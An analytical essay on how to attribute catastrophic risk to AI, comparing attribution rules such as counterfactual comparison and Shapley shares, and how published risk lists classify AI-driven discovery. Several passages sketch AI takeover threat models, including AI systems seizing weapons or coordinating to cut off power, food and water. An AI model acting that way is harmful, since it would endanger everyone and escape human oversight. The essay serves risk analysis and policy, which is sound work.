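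The overlap between independent lists of scenarios could be used to estimate how many remain unimagined. Suppose one team lists 40 ways that AI-driven research might cause a catastrophe, another team working independently lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so a rough guess is that it found half of all the scenarios such teams could find. That would make 60 in total, and the two lists together contain 50, so about ten would be missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

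The estimate of ten would be too low if both teams had read the same books and thought of the same obvious dangers. It also leaves out anything that no team could imagine with present knowledge. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this uncertainty. The method can replace part of the catch-all with better-founded estimates, but the analyst still has to choose a probability for the rest.

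Publishing the stories is itself risky. The tournament's funders were wary of even a forecasting question about extinction by pathogens, and a detailed account of how to cause such a disaster would be far more useful to an attacker. For the most dangerous scenarios, the teams could publish just the revised probability and share the story only with people who need it to build a defence.

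## Which risks to attribute to AI

Suppose an AI-run laboratory discovers a dangerous technology in 2035 that human researchers would have discovered in 2090 without AI. The laboratory publishes its results in good faith, and some years later a small group uses them to kill more than a billion people. Nobody had thought of the technology before its discovery, so the danger fell under the catch-all entry. Reasonable people who accept all these facts could still disagree about whether this was an AI risk, because they use different rules for what counts as one.

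To compare the rules, suppose the technology carries a 0.1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe from its discovery until defenders finish a protection 30 years later. The world is exposed from 2035 to 2065 with AI, and from 2090 to 2120 without it. The total risk is 3.0 per cent in both cases.

### One discovery under five rules

Under the direct-cause rule, a catastrophe counts as an AI risk only if an AI system itself does the damage, for example by seizing control of a country's weapons. In the 2035 case people do the damage, so none of the 3.0 per cent counts as AI risk. The rule is easy to apply and usually puts each catastrophe under a single heading. Its weakness is that AI's contribution to the technology makes no difference to the classification, even if AI invented all of it.

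The without-it rule compares the risk with AI to the risk if there had been no AI. In this case the result depends on when the period ends:

| Period ends in | Risk with AI | Risk without AI | Attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2065 | 3.0% | 0% | 3.0 points |
| 2100 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 points |
| 2120 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0 points |

It also depends on the assumption that people would have found the technology in 2090 without AI, which nobody could check. Nielsen thinks that superintelligent AI might quickly find dangerous technologies that people alone would take centuries to discover, or would never discover. If people would never have found this one, AI accounts for all 3.0 points in every row. If they were equally likely to have found it in 2090 or never, AI accounts for 2.5 points by 2100 and 1.5 by 2120.

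The analyst also has to decide what would have happened without AI. If AI helped to develop the protection, then defenders without AI might have needed 60 years instead of 30. The human discovery would then have carried a total risk of 5.8 per cent, and AI would have lowered the eventual risk by 2.9 points, even though AI made the discovery.

Toby Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that raises the probability of a catastrophe without directly causing it. A war between great powers is an example, because it might lead governments to build and use weapons they would have avoided in peacetime. In the 2035 case, AI is a risk factor for any period that ends before 2120. The label doesn't measure how much AI adds to the risk, so an analyst who wants a number has to return to the comparison of the risk with and without AI. But it lets the analyst classify the catastrophe as "misuse of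 a new technology" and still record that AI made it more likely.

Another option is to attribute to AI only the earlier arrival of the discovery. Since people would have made it anyway, AI adds nothing to the eventual risk, but any catastrophe comes 55 years sooner. A 3.0 per cent chance of losing 55 years is an expected loss of about 1.65 years. This is fair if the world would have been no better prepared in 2090 than in 2035. If governments would have used those 55 years to build better defences, AI has also made the catastrophe more likely, and counting only lost years would leave out that increase.

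The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the last rule to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. To calculate **Shapley shares**, an analyst adds the causes one at a time, notes how much each one raises the risk, and averages each cause's increases over every possible order.

In the 2035 case, weak governance might be a second cause alongside AI. If strong governance would have prevented the misuse entirely, the risk by 2100 is zero under strong governance, with or without AI. Under weak governance, the risk is 1.0 per cent without AI and 3.0 per cent with it.

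1. If the analyst adds AI first, it raises the risk by nothing, and weak governance then raises it by 3.0 points.
2. If the analyst adds weak governance first, it raises the risk by 1.0 point, and AI then raises it by 2.0.
3. The average is 1.0 point for AI and 2.0 points for weak governance.

The shares add up to 3.0 points, which is the total risk. Under the without-it rule, AI would get 2.0 points and weak governance 3.0, for a sum of 5.0, which is more than the total risk.

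### Why the parts can exceed the whole

The same thing can happen to the whole catch-all entry. Here are invented figures for unforeseen risk over a century:

| | Strong governance | Weak governance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI acceleration | 1% | 2% |
| AI acceleration | 2% | 6% |

The risk is 6 per cent with both causes present and would be 1 per cent with neither, so there are 5 percentage points to explain. Taking away AI acceleration lowers the risk from 6 to 2 per cent, so the without-it rule attributes 4 points to AI. Taking away weak governance also lowers it from 6 to 2, so the rule attributes 4 points to weak governance too, and the total is 8 points when there are only 5 to explain.

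The extra 3 points come from the combination. AI acceleration and weak governance each add 1 point on their own, and another 3 points appear only when both are present. Removing either cause removes those 3 points, so the without-it rule counts them once for each cause. Similarly, a fire needs both fuel and oxygen, so all of the damage depends on the fuel and all of it also depends on the oxygen. Both figures of 4 are correct, but adding them together counts the shared 3 points twice.

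Shapley shares avoid this by splitting the combined effect between the causes. The cause counted first adds 1 point and the cause counted second adds 4. Averaged over both orders, each cause gets 2.5 points, and the shares add up to the total of 5.

The without-it rule can also attribute too little risk. Suppose either cause alone would have raised the risk to 6 per cent, and having both raised it no further. Removing one cause would then leave the risk unchanged, so the rule assigns zero to each, although together they added 5 points. The Shapley shares are still 2.5 points each. A serious limitation of these shares is that they are the same whether fixing one problem would remove 4 points of risk or none.

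Shapley shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. For example, the analyst could split weak governance into weak policing and weak cooperation between states. If fixing either one would undo all the harm from weak governance, the split lowers AI's share from 2.5 points to 2 and gives the other two causes 1.5 each, even though nothing about the world has changed.

### Keeping a list of risks from counting anything twice

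A list of catastrophes can count the same risk twice by giving it two lines. An analyst might list engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, then add a line for "AI-accelerated discovery". Much of the risk on that line would already be counted under the first two.

One way to avoid this is to give every catastrophe a single line according to its direct cause, and to record the contribution of AI in a separate column. The figures below are invented, except that the last line uses the earlier example with weak governance:

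| Direct cause | Risk without AI | Added by AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unforeseen technology | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All causes | 4 | 11 | 15 |

Each line gives the chance, in percentage points, that its cause brings about the first catastrophe of the century, so the lines can be added. AI is the direct cause of 5 of the 15 points, but without AI the total would be 11 points lower. The other 6 points come from AI-accelerated discovery, which adds 2 to the risk from pandemics and 4 to the risk from unforeseen technologies. An analyst who also gave AI-accelerated discovery its own line would count those 6 points twice and report a total of 21.

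Because the danger is the same under either heading, someone who prefers to keep everything related to AI together can move those 6 points to an AI heading, as long as they subtract them from their original lines.

A governance column would need the same care. It could show that weak governance adds 4 points to the last line, but nobody should add it to the AI column. Some entries could also be negative, such as the AI entry for natural pandemics if AI made vaccines much faster to develop.

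### How published lists classify the danger

Ord's table lists unaligned AI, at about 1 in 10, separately from unforeseen risks. The technology in the 2035 case would probably have counted as an unforeseen risk, since nobody had thought of it and no AI system rebelled.

It is less clear how much misuse of AI Ord meant to include in the 1 in 10. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* distinguishes five possibilities:

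- AI systems that do not try to do what their operators want.
- Systems that do try, but make catastrophic mistakes.
- Systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator.
- Systems that serve the values people think they have, which turn out not to be the right ones.
- Systems with no goals of their own that cause instability, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers.

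Ord mainly discusses AI systems that seize control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to AI as "other threats". He may have included them in his estimate, thought them negligible, or not estimated them. The post points out that treating them as negligible would be odd in a table that includes a risk of one in a billion. None of the five possibilities clearly covers an AI system that does good science for honest operators and publishes a result that somebody else misuses.

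Ord's figures are 10 per cent for AI and 3.3 per cent for unforeseen risks. If half of the unforeseen risk depended on AI-driven discovery, moving that half to AI would raise the AI figure to about 11.7 per cent and lower the unforeseen figure to about 1.7 per cent. Raising the first without lowering the second would count the same risk twice and make the total higher than Ord's estimate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse draw the boundaries differently in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which lists "grand challenges" that would follow from very rapid AI progress. These include AI takeover, highly destructive technologies (such as new bioweapons, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals), concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. The list ends with "unknown unknowns", which covers technologies that nobody has imagined.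 MacAskill and Moorhouse think these might be most of the technologies to come. They add that new concepts are even harder to predict than new technologies, and could change how people think about everything else on the list.

Under the direct-cause rule, only the takeover entry is clearly an AI risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse include the others because rapid AI progress would bring them on sooner. They say society would face grand challenges even without an intelligence explosion, but that an explosion would make distant ones urgent. They explicitly do not argue that a fast century would turn out worse than a slow one, but they expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years, and think human decision-making would struggle to keep up. If it did struggle, AI would make catastrophe more likely as well as earlier.

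In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay with a category of risk that fits the 2035 case more closely. He imagines a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, and lists what a national security adviser should worry about. The geniuses might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use them to cause destruction, or a dictator might use them to seize power. The geniuses might also put everyone else out of work. Even if none of this happened, all the new technology they produced might destabilize the world.

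Amodei calls this last category "indirect effects", a catch-all for unknown unknowns. He assumes that people have solved the other four problems and are making a century of progress in a decade. Most of his examples are not weapons. Biologists might learn to increase human intelligence but make the people they change less stable or hungrier for power. AI systems might found a religion that converts millions, or direct people's lives so closely that they have no freedom. People might also struggle to find a purpose when machines do everything better.

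His catch-all is therefore narrower than Ord's in that it includes only dangers that follow from AI, while Ord's would include a weapon that humans invented unaided. It is broader in that it includes harms, such as a loss of purpose, that might fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Because of these differences, subtracting one catch-all from the other would make no sense.

Even in Amodei's scheme, the 2035 case could fit either of two categories. It would be misuse for destruction if the attackers used AI to build the weapon, but an indirect effect if they only read the laboratory's paper. The category would then depend on a detail of how the attackers worked, although AI made the discovery in both versions.

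The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no obvious category for unforeseen risks from AI-accelerated discovery. More than 100 independent experts guided the report, which covers risks linked to the most capable general-purpose AI systems, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. It sorts these risks into three categories, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Malicious use is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions occur when an AI system fails or operates outside its intended limits. Systemic risks are broader harms to society from the widespread use of AI.

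The AI in the 2035 laboratory did not malfunction, and the attackers may not have used AI at all. Faster science could count as a systemic effect, but the two headings in that category cover the labour market and human autonomy. If the technology were a pathogen, it might fit under biological and chemical risks. None of the eight headings covers unforeseen technologies. That is reasonable for a report about AI systems, because evidence about a technology nobody has imagined is hard to collect. But adding up only the dangers under these headings would leave out much of what AI might contribute to the catch-all entry.

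### Does the danger lie in AI or in discovery?

Nielsen thinks the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give to whoever used it, whether a person or the system itself, is a more basic problem than the system escaping human control. He uses ASI to mean systems that outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. Most discussion of AI risk focuses on loss of control, which he thinks puts the danger in the wrong place.

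The argument has four steps:

1. A deep understanding of nature brings destructive power along with benefits. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen argues that people could not have had the benefits without the danger.
2. Because the benefits are so large, people will want AI systems that discover as much as possible.
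3. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal. Restricting a system to safe discoveries requires people to agree on which ones are safe, and armies, companies and open-source developers will disagree. Some will build systems without restrictions, and others will remove the restrictions from existing systems.
4. Aligning a particular AI system, in the sense of making it do what its developers intend, therefore does not prevent dangerous discoveries, because somebody else's system can make them.

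Nielsen accepts a sceptic's remark that the worry is about scientific ingenuity, not AI in particular. He thinks enhancing human brains would be dangerous for the same reason. On this view, a sudden increase in the ability to discover things caused the 2035 catastrophe, and AI produced that increase. An analyst could record AI as a risk factor without losing anything important in the argument.

One of Nielsen's two conclusions is that people who find an AI takeover far-fetched should not dismiss existential risk from AI for that reason, since the danger from discovery would remain. This seems right, and it is a good argument against using the direct-cause rule alone.

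He also concludes, more controversially, that much alignment research has increased the danger, because it makes AI systems more useful and so speeds up their development. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about safety helped to develop it. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that popularity helped to start a race to build more powerful systems.

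In the invented table above, suppose alignment research halved the risk of takeover from 5 points to 2.5. If the research also sped up discovery enough to raise the unforeseen risk from 6 points to 7, the total would still fall by 1.5 points, but if it raised the unforeseen risk to 10, the total would rise by 1.5. Someone who looked only at the takeover line would miss this difference, because takeover risk falls by 2.5 points in both cases.

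But in Nielsen's example, how much alignment research sped up the AI race depends on what would have happened without it. If another method would have made chatbots presentable a few months later, the research brought the race forward by only a few months. The example shows that alignment work can speed up AI, but not by how much. Nielsen calls alignment a subsidiary goal, not a worthless one, and compares it to arm strength for a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics. He thinks AI companies will fund plenty of it because it improves their products.

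One reply to his argument is that an aligned AI could decline dangerous work. Developers might train it never to create a technology that human institutions could not handle. People have sometimes foreseen such dangers well in advance, as Szilard did with the chain reaction and biologists did with mirror bacteria, and a superintelligent system should be able to see further ahead than they could. Amodei similarly hopes that trustworthy AI systems will help people anticipate and prevent indirect effects, although he says this is not guaranteed.

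The reply is persuasive for a single laboratory but less so for a world with many, because the technology stays undiscovered only if every capable system declines. If ten laboratories could each make the discovery, and each one's AI independently had a 90 per cent chance of declining, the chance that all ten would decline would be only 35 per cent. If each had a 99 per cent chance, it would be 90 per cent. Even a very intelligent system might also have no warning of some dangers, such as easy nukes.

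Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger version of the reply, which Nielsen discusses in a postscript. Byrnes argues that if a single ASI ends up more powerful than everything else, aligning that system is what matters, because it could decline to make a dangerous discovery and also stop everyone else from making it. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only one part of making such a system safe. An ASI with that much power would also face the objection raised against world government, that nobody could escape it if it went wrong.

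Aligned superintelligence may also arrive too late to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some challenges will arise before it exists, and they think highly destructive technologies could be among them. They therefore recommend general preparations, including better forecasting tools and officials who already know how to use AI, because these would help even with challenges that nobody has foreseen.

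A different objection is that an AI takeover might not need any new technology. AI systems could come to run robots much like today's, along with power stations, farms and water supplies. If those systems acted together, they could cut people off from power, food and water. Caution about scientific discoveries would not prevent this.

Nielsen could reply that the dangerous technology is the AI itself, and he describes takeover as the most discussed example of a vulnerable world. But he concedes that the first ASI would probably be extremely expensive, so it would not fit his definition of a recipe for ruin, although he expects cheaper ones to follow. The objection holds against treating takeover as just another dangerous discovery. A takeover with existing robots and a human attack with an AI-discovered weapon could each happen without the other, and preventing them requires different work,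 so any list of risks should include them separately.

### Which rule to use

An analyst comparing causes, for example to say whether AI or weak governance contributes more to the danger, needs shares of the risk that add up to the total. Shapley shares do this if the analyst specifies which causes to include. They become impractical when there are many causes, because they require a risk estimate for every combination. Two causes have four combinations, and ten have 1,024. For a long list, it is more realistic to list each catastrophe once, under its direct cause, and show the difference AI makes in a separate column.

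A funder setting a budget needs to know how much paying for a particular measure would reduce the risk. In the example with a 6 per cent risk, suppose that strengthening governance would cost $10 billion and preventing AI acceleration $40 billion. Either would remove 4 points if done first, so the funder should start with governance, at 0.4 points per billion dollars. Preventing AI acceleration would then remove only 1 more point, or 0.025 points per billion. A funder who still assumed 4 points would expect four times too much from the second measure. Shapley shares, at 2.5 points for each measure, would also mislead, because no purchase in the example removes that amount.

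The attackers caused the deaths directly and are the obvious people to punish. The laboratory's liability is harder to judge. It could argue that humans would have made the same discovery in 2090, but this is a poor defence against claims from the families of people who died in 2040. Those people would otherwise have lived for years or decades longer, so the harm to them may lie entirely in the discovery being made earlier.

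The without-it rule also has a gap when two AI-run laboratories make the discovery in the same month, because each could truthfully say that the catastrophe would have happened without its work. Dividing the blame between them, as Shapley shares do, is fairer than letting both go free. But negligence normally requires that a laboratory should have foreseen the harm it caused, which is hardest to show when the risk was unforeseen. A legislature could instead make laboratories pay for such harm whether or not they could have foreseen it, which would give them a reason to look for dangers before publishing.

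A decision about slowing AI down requires comparing the risk with and without the slowdown, rather than with and without AI. Under the original figures, AI adds 2.0 percentage points to the risk by 2100 in the 2035 case, but a slowdown that delays the discovery by ten years does not remove all of that increase. If the protection still takes 30 years, the world is exposed from 2045 to 2075 and the risk by 2100 is still 3.0 per cent. If defenders use the extra decade to finish the protection 20 years after the discovery, the risk falls to 2.0 per cent. If the slowdown also holds back the AI tools they need, and the protection takes 40 years, the risk rises to 3.9 per cent.
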